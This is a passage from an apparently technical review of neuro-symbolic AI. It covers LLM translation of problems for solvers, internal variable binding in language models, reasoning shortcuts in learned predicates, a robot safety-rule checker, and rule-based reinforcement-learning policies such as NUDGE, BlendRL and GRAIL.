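A language model can answer a problem written in ordinary language by reasoning in words, or it can translate the problem into formulas and pass them to a solver. Logic-LM and LINC popularized this use of solvers in 2023. In Logic-LM, the model uses any error messages from the solver to revise its translation. LINC translates the problem into first-order logic several times, runs a theorem prover on each translation, and takes the most common answer. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) reports that such translation can outperform direct prompting on problems with many steps.

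The solver makes no logical mistakes, so the errors enter in translation. For example, "every red block is clear" should become ∀x (red(x) → clear(x)). If the model writes ∧ instead of →, the formula means that everything is both red and clear, and the solver will derive that a blue block is red. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists other typical mistakes, such as writing "there exists" for "for all" or swapping a predicate's arguments, which would put B on A instead of A on B. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) notes that using "like" in one formula and "likes" in another can break a proof, because a solver treats them as unrelated predicates. The model may also invent a premise.

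A missing parenthesis is relatively harmless because the solver reports it. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) distinguishes such failures from formulas that run but have the wrong meaning, where the solver answers a different problem without reporting an error. About half of the 1,803 wrong translations that Rabern and colleagues collected were well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning. However, *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) argues that flaws in FOLIO and another dataset have made models look worse at translation than they are.

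Whether a model should answer directly or translate the problem for a solver depends on which is harder, the translation or the proof. In *LogicSkills*, o3 translated 95.3% of single sentences correctly. If errors were independent and all sentences equally hard, it would translate four premises and a conclusion correctly only 79% of the time. It judged short arguments directly with 98.8% accuracy, so using a solver for those would probably have made it less accurate. A solver suits the Prolog problems better, because they are already formal and their proofs are long. A model with access to an interpreter could run the program and report the answer.

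### Variables inside the model

Correct answers do not show how a model computes them, so some researchers change its internal states and observe the effect. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model short texts, such as one that placed Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They suspected that the model marks "Alice" and "France" with one internal label and "Bob" and "Thailand" with another.

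To test this, they estimated the difference between the two labels by averaging over many texts. They added this difference to the internal vectors for "France" and subtracted it from those for "Thailand". If the model uses the labels to match people with countries, it should now place Alice in Bangkok. Its accuracy on the original question about Alice fell from 99% to 0%. When they also swapped the labels of the names, the pairs matched again and accuracy returned to 97%. Random vectors of the same kind had almost no effect.

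These labels resemble the position codes that Assouel and colleagues found for objects in images, but they work less well for long lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used texts with twenty groups of bound words and found that position alone determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of one model's behaviour. All nine models they tested also looked up words through their partners and through direct pointers to the answer.

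Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for variables in a rule. They gave Llama3-70B two examples of a pattern such as "lamp tree lamp" and asked it to complete a third. The pattern was either ABA or ABB, with random words, and the model was right 95% of the time. They found three groups of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions:

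1. Heads in early layers represent each word by its role, A or B.
2. Heads in middle layers predict the role of the next word.
3. Heads in late layers find the word that has this role in the current example.

"Lamp tree lamp" and "tree lamp lamp" both end in "lamp", but the last word has role A in the first and role B in the second. When Yang and colleagues copied the output of the early heads from one prompt into the other, the model's prediction shifted towards the other rule. Disabling the most important heads of any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Disabling other heads in the same layers had this effect only when almost all heads were disabled. The vectors still contained some information about the particular words, so the roles were not perfectly abstract.

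Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small models from scratch to find out where such roles come from. They swapped the roles inside each model and measured how often its answer changed to the one the other rule gives. The answer almost never changed in models trained on 200 examples, but always did in models trained on 100,000. Simple networks without attention developed the same kind of roles, so the variety of the training data mattered more than the design of the network.

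In another experiment, each training word appeared only in role A or only in role B. The models answered new problems of this kind almost perfectly, but without following the rule. Swapping the roles inside the models had almost no effect, and those trained on only 100 different words failed when Li and Webb reversed the words' roles at test time.

*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) found that five models carry out the steps of deduction in the same order. Earlier layers match the conditions of rules, and later layers select a rule and then its premises. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) looked for binding, the assignment of concepts to roles, in the part of a model's internal state that represents the concepts it can put into words. Changing this part did not change which role the model gave to which concept, so binding may take place elsewhere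 in the network.

### Is this logical inference?

Logical inference depends on the form of the premises, not on what the words mean. Nonsense words barely affect the models in *LogicSkills*, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solves most planning tasks even when every name is a random string. Its success on tasks with hundreds of new objects is hard to explain unless it uses something like variables, and researchers have found such variables directly in smaller models through interventions. These results are good evidence that the best models can apply a rule to objects they have never encountered, as inference with variables requires.

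The main argument against language models' ability to reason logically is that they do it unreliably. Al-Negheimish and colleagues conclude that models have not learned a robust general procedure for working backwards from a query to the facts. Failures on the largest problems are weak evidence for this, since the models did not write enough to complete the proofs. But the four open models also failed on 30% of the problems at depth 10, where a program has only about 95 rules.

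The models' explanations were often wrong even when their answers were right. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 queries, but only 34 of the summaries of its reasoning identified the fact that was actually missing. Another 21 attributed the rejection to facts that could be proved. OpenAI publishes only summaries of the model's reasoning, so the full reasoning may have been better. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's reasoning is public, and it identified the missing fact in only 11% of the model's correct rejections.

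A model can also write an invalid step that it is able to identify as invalid. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had 24 models write formal proofs and then showed them single steps from such proofs in isolation. Models often rejected steps that they had written. A Prolog interpreter cannot be inconsistent in this way, because it applies the same procedure every time. Like people, the models seem to have learned many valid forms of inference that they do not always use.

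## Why learned predicates can acquire the wrong meaning

Differentiable inference can train a detector for on(x, y) from labels for above(x, z) alone, so people only have to label the conclusions. But the corrections passed back through the rules train the detector only to make the conclusions correct, and a network can often do that with predicates that don't have their intended meanings.

### Learning digits from their sums

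The standard test case is digit addition, which DeepProbLog used in 2018. The system receives two pictures of handwritten digits, and the only label is their sum. For each picture, a network assigns a probability to each of the ten digits, and a fixed rule adds up the probabilities of all digit pairs with that sum. Training adjusts the network to increase this total.

Suppose the pictures show a 4 and a 5, so the label is 9. The network gives the first picture a 60% chance of being a 3 and a 40% chance of being a 4. It gives the second picture equal chances of being a 5 or a 6. Two pairs then add up to 9: 3 and 6, with probability 0.30, and 4 and 5, with probability 0.20. The wrong pair is more probable, so gradient descent makes the network more confident that the second picture is a 6, an error that only training on other sums can correct.

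*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 readings of the four digits fit the labels, and 59 of them are wrong.

Further tasks with the same digits can rule out wrong readings. If the labels also show whether the first digit is larger than the second, 15 readings remain. If they give the product instead, 4 remain. Marconato and colleagues write that the sum and product leave only the correct reading, but swapping 4 and 5 changes neither the sum nor the product. If the labels include the sums, the products and a sum that links the two pairs, such as 5 + 3 = 8, only the correct reading remains.

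Marconato, Vergari and colleagues tested this remedy on a few digit pairs in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023). They trained DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and Semantic Loss, a method that penalises a network for outputs that violate the rules. They measured digit recognition by F1, a score out of 100 that counts both missed and false detections. Training on sums alone gave digit scores of about 0, training on products alone gave 38 to 78, and training on both gave 98 to 100. Training on several tasks can thus teach the intended meanings without digit labels, but someone has to find tasks that exclude the wrong ones.

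Relations can go wrong in the same way. Suppose that the labels only state which blocks touch in a stack, and that the rules are:

touching(x, y) ← on(x, y)
touching(x, y) ← on(y, x)

A network that learns "on" backwards, so that on(x, y) holds when y rests on x, gets every label right. The error doesn't matter until someone adds the rule that a block is clear when no other block is on it. If A is on B and B is on C, the system concludes that C is clear, and the robot arm pulls out the bottom block.

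### Counting the possible meanings

A reasoning shortcut is a wrong assignment of meanings to predicates that still yields the right final answers. The term comes from *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023). Later that year, Marconato and colleagues worked out how to count shortcuts.

Let g be the true values of all predicates in a scene, and let β(g) be the answer that the rules give for them. Let α be a mapping from the true values to the values that the network reports. The network answers every training example correctly if

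β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in training.

The number of shortcuts is the number of mappings α that meet this condition, minus one for the mapping that leaves everything unchanged.

For example, a car might have to stop exactly when there is a red light or a pedestrian. The two predicates have four combinations of values, of which three mean "stop" and one means "go". The car still acts correctly if the network reports any "stop" combination as any other, so there are 3³ = 27 possible mappings, of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts. One shortcut reports pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians. The car still stops whenever it should, but if someone reuses the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when there are pedestrians in the road at a green light.

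An agent that learns from rewards has the same problem. Marconato and colleagues describe a game in which the agent must reach a pickaxe and a gem before reaching a door. An agent that confuses the pickaxe with the gem can still earn the full reward, and the mistake does harm only in a new task that treats the two differently.

In general, an answer that M combinations can produce multiplies the number of mappings by M^M. For digit addition with all 100 pairs of digits, the product is more than 10^78. This assumes the network looks at both pictures at once and can report any pair with the correct sum. If the same network must read each picture separately, no shortcuts remain, because two pictures of a digit d must add up to 2d, and only the reading d gives this sum.

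A network that processes each picture separately can still predict every label correctly while misreading the digits. Suppose each picture shows 0 or 1, and the label states whether the two digits differ. A network that processes both pictures together has 15 such shortcuts, while one that processes them separately still has one, which swaps 0 and 1.

The number of shortcuts therefore depends on the rules, the combinations in the training data, the mappings that the network can represent, and the training objective, since an extra penalty can exclude some mappings. Researchers can estimate this number before training. *rsbench*, a collection of test tasks from 2024, includes a program that writes the condition as a propositional formula and estimates how many solutions the formula has. Takemura and colleagues (2026) wrote another program that checks whether the rules and data leave any shortcuts.

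The formula assumes that each image determines the values of its predicates and that these values determine the answer. The first assumption fails when a block is half hidden from a robot's camera. The formula also doesn't predict whether training will produce a shortcut or the right meanings.

### How often training finds a shortcut

To find out, Marconato and colleagues trained systems on every possible combination of inputs until they had 30 nearly perfect models of each kind. They then counted how many had learned a shortcut:

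| Task | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the number of 1s among three bits is odd | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Digit addition | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |

In the first task, the networks received the bits instead of pictures, so poor vision cannot explain the result. When each bit or digit had to be read separately, the figure fell to 0% in all six cases.

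This remedy failed when the training data left out many combinations. In MNIST-EvenOdd, a version of digit addition, training covered only 16 of the 100 pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The systems read each digit separately and scored 85 to 99 on the sums, but less than 1 on the digits. Penalising networks that could not reconstruct the images from the labels they had assigned did not improve the digit scores. This penalty prevents a network from giving two digits the same label, but the network can still swap their labels.

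Labelling some of the digits helped only in combination with other measures. With labels alone, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks scored less than 1 on the digits. With labels and a term that encourages the network to use all ten digits, they reached 88 and 99, while Semantic Loss reached only 42. In the worst case, labels have to cover every combination of predicate values, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and misclassify the rest. Classifying each object separately reduces the number of labels needed, because a label for a digit in one pair then applies to that digit in every pair.

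The third test used dashcam images from real traffic, with 21 predicates and rules for when a car may drive on, stop or turn. DeepProbLog scored 71 on the actions but only 39 on the predicates. Adding predicate labels raised the predicate score to 61 and lowered the action score to 68. A developer who chose the system with the better action score would therefore get the worse predicates.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reduces labelling by using a few labelled examples of each predicate as prototypes. The network classifies a new image by how close it is to these prototypes, which works if images with the same predicate value form a cluster in the network's internal space. The method greatly improved the predicates on digit and driving tasks from *rsbench*, though Marconato and colleagues note in their 2025 overview that it did not remove all shortcuts from the driving task.

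Training data can also include labels by accident. In 2019, Po-Wei Wang and colleagues presented SATNet, a network layer that learns logical constraints from solved examples. Connected to a digit classifier, it solved about 63% of Sudoku puzzles given as pictures, apparently without any labels for the pictures. Oscar Chang and colleagues showed in 2020 that the training targets included the digits in the pictures, which gave the classifier their labels. Without the leaked labels, the system solved no puzzles. Topan, Rolnick and Si restored its performance in 2021 by first clustering the digit images without labels.

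### Uncertainty about meanings

If the training answers do not determine what a predicate means, the network should at least be uncertain about its meaning. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) showed that a common simplification, the independence assumption, prevents this uncertainty.

In the earlier example, a system sees two pictures, each of a 0 or a 1, and a label for whether the digits differ. If the first picture shows a 1 and the second a 0, the label fits both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a well-calibrated system would give each reading a probability of 0.5. But most neuro-symbolic systems treat the symbols as independent given the image. To express this uncertainty, such a system has to give each digit a 0.5 probability of being 1. It then also gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) a probability of 0.25 each, which makes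 the wrong label as likely as the right one, so it can fit the label fully only by giving one reading a probability of 1.

In 20 training runs, every network learned to predict the labels, but 11 swapped 0 and 1, about as many as expected by chance. A network that scored the four pairs jointly learned to give each of the two readings a probability of 0.5. It also needed a different training objective, which rewards equal probabilities for all readings that fit the label, because even flexible networks tend to put nearly all the probability on one reading.

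Other researchers had doubted that the independence assumption causes trouble in typical problems. Van Krieken and colleagues replied that the problem used to defend the assumption had no shortcuts. They also proved that, when there are shortcuts, systems that assume independence can represent uncertainty about which reading is correct only in extremely rare cases.

Two methods avoid the assumption on larger problems. BEARS (2024) trains several networks, pushes them towards different readings and averages their outputs, so the average is uncertain wherever the networks disagree. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, a second paper by van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), uses a network that fills in the symbols step by step, so each choice can depend on earlier ones. The paper compares the methods on MNIST Half, an *rsbench* version of digit addition whose labels do not determine all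 the digits. The last column gives the average gap between the network's confidence in a digit and how often it is right.

| Method | Sums correct | Digits correct | Sums correct on unfamiliar pairs | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 98% | 43% | 6% | 69 points |
| BEARS with DeepProbLog | 99% | 43% | 6% | 37 points |
| Diffusion (one of two versions) | 99% | 71% | 28% | 5 points |

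DeepProbLog, BEARS and the diffusion model all look nearly perfect if one checks only the sums. BEARS reads the digits no better than DeepProbLog but is much less overconfident. On *rsbench*'s driving task, F1 for the predicates was 10 for DeepProbLog and 19 for both BEARS and the diffusion model, so none of them recovered the predicates' meanings.

Knowing which predicates are uncertain is still useful because people can label those first. Marconato and colleagues report that this corrects shortcuts with fewer labels than using the uncertainty estimates of ordinary systems, which tend to assign high confidence even to wrong predicates.

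### When the rules are new or learned

So far the rules were given and correct. If the system has to learn them too, a wrong rule can compensate for a wrong predicate. Suppose the task is to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training data never contain an even digit followed by an odd one. A system could label even digits 0 and odd digits 1, and learn to subtract the second value from the first. This gives the correct answer for every training pair: 0 for two even or two odd digits, and 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one. For an even digit followed by an odd one, it gives −1 instead of 1.

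Marconato and colleagues report that such joint shortcuts can vastly outnumber ordinary ones, and that many remedies for ordinary shortcuts don't work on joint ones. Even predicate labels are not enough, because a system can learn the right predicates and still learn a wrong rule.

In *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, a short AAMAS conference paper, Shahid and Rothe (2026) tested whether a system that learns to recognise symbols thereby learns to reason with them. They used visual puzzles with first-order constraints, and the test puzzles introduced new entities, new relations, or longer or different chains of rules. Their system, iLTN, extends Logic Tensor Networks. It assigns a probability to each possible solution, then repeatedly measures how far these probabilities violate the constraints and adjusts them, using more rounds for harder puzzles.

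They compared three kinds of training:

- Grounding-only training went from images to solutions without an explicit reasoning procedure. Accuracy was high on familiar puzzles and fell sharply on all three kinds of new ones.
- Reasoning-only training gave the system correct symbols and trained only the repeated adjustment.
- Joint training of perception and reasoning was much more robust than grounding-only training. In several cases it also compared favourably with reasoning-only training, perhaps because uncertain input made the reasoning more tolerant of errors.

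The paper gives no figures for the size of these differences. The comparison doesn't show that correct predicates are insufficient for reasoning, because the grounding-only system lacked a reasoning procedure and may also have learned shortcuts. A cleaner test would measure that system's predicates directly before changing the rules.

### Safety rules on real robot images

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, did measure the predicates, on images of a real robot. Their system, NEUPRO, checks whether a scene violates safety rules that people have written. One such rule might be:

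unsafe ← holding(robot, x) ∧ sharp(x) ∧ close(x, person)

The system works in three steps:

1. Grounding DINO, a pre-trained detector that finds objects from text descriptions, locates the objects that the rule mentions.
2. A small trainable network scores ground atoms such as holding(robot, scissors) from the detector's features for those objects.
3. A differentiable reasoner, which uses the same arithmetic as the Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoner, combines the scores with background knowledge, for example that scissors are sharp.

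The training labels mark which rules each image satisfies or violates, and the error flows back to the network that scores the atoms. NEUPRO can also use labels for some of the predicates. Ye and colleagues collected a dataset for this purpose, called REASON, with seven tasks involving people or objects near the robot.

They compared NEUPRO with an image classifier trained separately for each task and with Qwen3.5, a vision-language model with 9 billion parameters. The table gives the accuracy of the safe-or-unsafe judgements.

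| Task | NEUPRO | Image classifier | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 100% | 84% | 50% |
| Cabinet | 96% | 96% | 62% |
| Near | 99% | 79% | 39% |
| Above | 100% | 98% | 78% |
| Collision | 100% | 96% | 75% |
| Close | 100% | 98% | 80% |
| Pointing | 92% | 86% | 77% |
| All tasks together | 92% | not tested | 55% |

The classifier comes close to NEUPRO on most tasks, so high accuracy alone does not show that NEUPRO learned the right predicates. Ye and colleagues also tested eight predicates directly, which is more informative. NEUPRO was more accurate than Qwen3.5 and a smaller vision-language model on all eight, though the test used only five images for each predicate. The predicates also stayed accurate with new objects and in tasks other than the one they were trained on, where a shortcut would probably cause errors.

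Another test kept the spatial relation the same and changed the object. For example, holding a cup above a laptop is unsafe, but holding a towel there is safe. NEUPRO classified all the scenes correctly. Qwen3.5 got 0% right with hard objects and 96% with soft ones, so it labeled almost everything safe. Adding the rules to its prompt raised its accuracy to 36% with hard objects but lowered it to 76% with soft ones.

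The design limits shortcuts in several ways. The network scores each atom from the relevant objects, and several rules can share a predicate. The background knowledge specifies which objects are sharp, so the network does not have to learn this. The pre-trained detector already distinguishes scissors from people. Marconato and colleagues expect such pre-training to help with elementary concepts like colour and shape, because matching huge numbers of images with captions requires them. But they also cite evidence that pre-trained models make mistakes about basic visual concepts, and Qwen3.5's results suggest that a model's prior knowledge can be a poor source of predicate labels. However, Qwen3.5 is a small model, and Ye and colleagues did not test the strongest ones.

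NEUPRO judges single images and does not choose the robot's movements, despite the word "control" in the paper's title. It cannot detect when a cup is about to fall, and people must write every rule and supply the background knowledge. If Grounding DINO misses a pair of scissors, the reasoner has no atoms about them, and NEUPRO may classify a dangerous scene as safe.

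## Reinforcement learning with first-order rules as the policy

To act on its conclusions, an agent needs a policy, a function that chooses its next action from what it has observed. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, which can be zero or negative. The policy gives each action a probability, and training raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected and lowers it for those that led to less. A separate network, the critic, usually estimates how much reward to expect. Nobody labels the right actions, so training may have to adjust hundreds of earlier choices using one reward at the end of a game.

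In most such agents, the policy is a network that turns pixels into actions, but it can also be a set of first-order rules whose conclusions are actions.

### From rules to action probabilities

In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her joey at the top of the screen, while monkeys attack her. Two useful rules are:

right ← ladder(y) ∧ left_of(player, y) ∧ same_floor(player, y)
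up ← ladder(y) ∧ on_ladder(player, y) ∧ same_floor(player, y)

Under the first rule, the player goes right if she is left of a ladder on her floor. The variable y ranges over every ladder in the level, however many there are. The agent reapplies the rules to each new frame, so it acts on its conclusions in a closed loop.

Differentiable forward chaining gives each action a value, which the agent must turn into a probability. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *BlendRL*, give an example with one ladder:

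1. The valuation functions give same_floor the value 0.9, left_of 0.8 and on_ladder 0.3.
2. Multiplying the conditions gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for "right" and 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for "up".
3. The agent multiplies each result by the weight of its rule, here 1. With a weight of 0.5, "right" would get only 0.36.
4. A softmax turns the values into probabilities. "Right" gets exp(0.72) / (exp(0.72) + exp(0.27)) ≈ 0.61, and "up" gets 0.39.

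If several rules recommend the same action, a smooth maximum combines their values before the last step. Training changes the weights to give more influence to rules that often lead to reward.

Softmax keeps the actions' probabilities rather close together. Even if "right" had the value 1 and "up" the value 0, "right" would get a probability of only 0.73, unless the system scaled up the values first. An older formula avoids this. If the values add up to less than 1, it adds an equal share of the remainder to each value, and otherwise it divides each value by the sum. In the example, the remainder is 0.01, so "right" gets 0.725. The formula also encourages the agent to learn definite rules. If the agent always divided by the sum, the values 0.02 and 0.01 would give the same probabilities as 0.8 and 0.4, so training would do little to raise them.

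### Learning which rules to use

The older formula comes from Jiang and Luo (2019), in *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning*, who adapted differentiable ILP to learn from rewards instead of labelled examples. In one task, their agent had to stack four scattered blocks in a single column. It received 1 for finishing and −0.02 for every move before that. It learned when to move a block, and it invented four helper predicates, including this one for blocks that stand directly on the floor:

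pred2(x) ← on(x, y) ∧ floor(y)

Together, the learned rules move a clear block from the floor to the top of a column at least two blocks high. They select no move when all the blocks are on the floor, which is how every training episode began, so the agent had to start with a random move.

Jiang and Luo supplied the program that turned each state into ground atoms and templates that limited the form of the rules. They also had to supply the predicate for clear blocks, because defining it requires negation, which their rule language lacks.

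Templates produce too many candidate rules when a game has many objects and relations. *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) presents NUDGE, a system that narrows the search using a neural agent that already plays the game. NUDGE starts with a simple rule, such as "jump if there is an enemy", and adds one condition at a time, such as "the enemy is close". It keeps the rules whose actions best match the neural agent's, then trains the weights of these rules on rewards.

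The weights strongly affect performance. In Loot, a game about opening chests with matching keys, NUDGE averaged a return (total reward per episode) of 5.66. With all weights fixed at 1, the same rules scored 0.51, about as much as random play. Delfosse and colleagues supplied the predicates, their valuation functions and the trained neural agent. The search depends on that agent, because if the agent never jumps, NUDGE has no basis for choosing between jumping rules.

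In both systems, rules choose single movements. They can also choose among whole skills, as Mitchener, Tuckey and colleagues (2022), in *Detect, Understand, Act*, showed in a simulated arena with tasks from research on animal cognition. In some tasks, for example, the food can only be behind the one object that is large enough to hide it. The system has three parts:

- An object detector and tracker turns the camera image into logical facts.
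- Learned rules, which may contain "not" and preferences, choose a skill.
- A neural network, trained in advance, carries out the skill until it succeeds or runs out of time.

The system learned its rules from seven examples by inductive logic programming, without rewards from the arena. On 900 unseen arenas, it beat the best results of a 2019 competition in seven task categories. Mitchener and colleagues supplied the detector and the skills, and the seven examples do not cover the training of the skills. Unlike the other two systems, this one takes pixels as input, but failing a task does not correct the detector.

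### When the environment changes

Rules with variables should carry over to new situations. Jiang and Luo tested this by changing the block tasks after training and comparing their agent with a small neural network. These are the average returns for stacking:

| Blocks | Learned rules | Neural network | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four, as in training | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Four, with two of them swapped | 0.91 | −0.98 | 0.94 |
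| Seven | 0.83 | −0.98 | 0.88 |

A return of −0.98 means the network never finished within the 50 moves allowed. It had a separate input for each block in each position, so the inputs for the fifth, sixth and seventh blocks were always 0 during training. A network that shares its weights among objects, such as a Neural Logic Machine, would have been a stronger baseline.

Another task, crossing a grid without falling off a cliff, suggests that the network's training was also too narrow. When the agent always started in the same corner during training, the network failed from every other starting point. When a random wind blew during training, which probably took the agent to more parts of the grid, the network outscored the rules from all three new starting points, for example by 0.84 to 0.73 from the top left. On larger grids, the network failed again, while the rules still earned a positive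 return.

Delfosse and colleagues gave their neural agent the same descriptions of objects that NUDGE received, so differences in vision cannot explain the results. In one game, the player fetches a key and takes it to a door while avoiding an enemy. With five enemies in a larger world, NUDGE's average return was 3.6, compared with −20.9 for the neural agent and −22.5 for random play.

In another game, a fish must eat smaller fish and avoid bigger ones. Delfosse and colleagues changed the game so that colour mattered instead of size, and replaced "is bigger" with "has the same colour" in NUDGE's rules. With the edited rules, NUDGE scored 3.26, while the neural agent scored −0.37. The result shows that people can easily edit such a policy, but not that the agent adapted by itself.

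### Rules for the route, a network for the reflexes

Some skills are hard to put into rules, such as timing a punch or dodging a coconut. BlendRL therefore runs two policies side by side. A neural policy reads the pixels, a logic policy reads a list of objects, and the agent mixes their action probabilities:

π = β · π_neural(pixels) + (1 − β) · π_logic(objects)

The mixing weight β lies between 0 and 1 and changes from frame to frame. If β is 0.8, the neural policy assigns probability 0.1 to going right, and the logic policy assigns it 0.6, then the agent goes right with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2.

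In the main experiments, weighted rules determine β. One rule favours the neural policy if a monkey is close to the player, and another favours the logic policy if nothing is near. Training adjusts the neural policy and the weights of the action and mixing rules together. An extra term in the objective rewards values of β near 0.5, so that the agent does not abandon either policy early.

The language model GPT-4o wrote the predicates, the rules and the code for the valuation functions. This took less invention than it may seem, because the prompts described each rule in English. The objects came from OCAtari, a library that reads their positions from the memory of the emulated game console. Shindo and colleagues report these average scores:

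| Game | Neural agent | NUDGE | BlendRL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 790 | 3,058 | 12,619 | 2,739 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 64 | 4,204 | 4,425 |
| Donkey Kong | 2,080 | 122 | 3,541 | 7,320 |

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that rescues divers, shoots sharks and must surface for oxygen. The neural agent learned to shoot sharks but never refilled its oxygen, because the player loses points for surfacing without a diver. NUDGE, which has only the rules, used the same ones as BlendRL and scored less than random play, so BlendRL's advantage over it comes from the neural policy. The comparison put NUDGE at a disadvantage, though, because Shindo and colleagues deliberately left punching, shooting and jumping over barrels out of the prompts for the rules to test whether the neural policy could make up for the missing rules.

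The comparison with people is rough because the Kangaroo agents played a version that had no falling coconuts and repeated the first level. The neural agent, trained with a common method called PPO, is also far from the best of its kind. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari collection, though with far more training.

BlendRL still scored points when Shindo and colleagues removed the enemies or barrels from the games and, in Kangaroo, also moved the ladders. The neural agent scored 0 in all three modified games, presumably because it had learned to earn its points from enemies. BlendRL averaged 187, 113 and 263, although the results varied widely between runs.

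### Learning what "left of" means

BlendRL learns how much each rule matters, but its valuation functions are fixed, and a definition of a predicate that works well in one game may be useless in another. In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder only helps if the ladder is on the same floor. In Seaquest, a diver counts as "to the right" at any depth. In Skiing, the player must steer before reaching a gate, so "left of the flags" has to refer to flags further down the slope.

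GRAIL, which Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, built on top of BlendRL, learns these meanings by playing. It replaces the valuation function for each spatial predicate with a small network that has about 2,300 weights. Its only inputs are the horizontal and vertical distances between two objects, divided by the width and height of the screen:

v( (x₁ − x₂)/W, (y₁ − y₂)/H )

Because the network receives distances instead of positions, it gives the same truth value if both objects move together.

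Rewards alone may give these networks the wrong meanings, as with reasoning shortcuts. GRAIL therefore also uses a rough sketch of each concept. A language model, either Claude 4 Sonnet or GPT-4o, receives a description of the game and writes a short Python function that turns the same two distances into a truth value. During training, GRAIL compares the learned function with the sketch at 2,401 points, a grid of 49 by 49 possible distances. If the sketch gives the value g at some point and the network gives v, the penalty is

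−g log v − (1 − g) log(1 − v)

Suppose the sketch gives 1 for a player who is clearly left of the ladder. The penalty is 0.11 if the network gives 0.9, and 2.30 if it gives 0.1. The alignment loss is the average penalty over all points and predicates, and GRAIL adds it to BlendRL's usual loss:

L = L_BlendRL + (1 − γ · t/T) · c · L_alignment

Here c sets the strength of the alignment, t is the current training step and T is the total number of steps. The influence of the sketches stays constant when γ = 0 and shrinks steadily to zero when γ = 1, in which case the sketches guide early training and the rewards guide the rest.

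Shindo and colleagues first tested the logic policy alone, in versions of the games without enemies:

| Source of the valuation functions | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| None (neural agent) | 1,045 | 453 |
| Rewards only | 1,280 | 953 |
| Claude's sketches, unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| GPT-4o's sketches, unchanged | 1,112 | 783 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o's sketches | 3,540 | 874 |
| GRAIL with Claude's sketches | 3,625 | 981 |
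| Expert functions from BlendRL | 3,683 | 983 |

In Kangaroo, neither rewards nor sketches were enough alone, but together they nearly matched the expert functions. In Seaquest, rewards alone did almost as well, so the sketches added little. The reported results somewhat favour GRAIL, because Shindo and colleagues tried four strengths of alignment and reported the best. The "expert" label also needs qualifying, because the earlier BlendRL paper credits GPT-4o with writing such functions.

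The learned functions differ visibly from the sketches. For "left of the ladder" in Kangaroo, GPT-4o's sketch covered nearly the full width of each floor but too little of its height. Claude's covered nearly the full height of the screen but didn't extend far enough from the ladder. GRAIL learned bands that follow the floors. In Skiing, it learned a diagonal region uphill of each flag, where the player still has time to steer. In Kangaroo, the agent reached its goal more often as its functions moved away from the sketches.

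### Why the meanings had to come first

Unlike BlendRL, GRAIL does not train all its parts at once. Shindo and colleagues explain this by a circular dependency. The agent cannot learn which rules are useful until it has learned what their predicates mean, and the rewards correct the predicates only through the rules.

A good rule can lose its influence during training because one of its predicates is wrong. A rule with weight w and a single condition with truth value v gives its action the value w · v. The derivative with respect to v is w, and the derivative with respect to w is v. Suppose that left_of starts out true mainly when the player is to the right of the ladder. The rule "go right if left of a ladder" then leads the player away from the ladder. Training can correct left_of or lower the rule's weight. If the weight falls to 0.05, left_of receives only a twentieth of the correction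 it would get at a weight of 1, and may stay wrong.

GRAIL breaks the circle with two training stages:

1. The agent learns the valuation functions in the simplified game, without enemies and without a neural policy. The rule weights are fixed, and only major achievements earn a reward, such as reaching the joey. This stage takes 10 million steps.
2. The agent plays the full game with the valuation functions frozen. It trains a new neural policy and the mixing rules for 60 million steps.

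Freezing the predicates keeps them from drifting towards whatever earns quick points, but it also means that failures in the full game cannot correct them. Shindo and colleagues describe training without this split as a natural next step.

### More points, fewer goals

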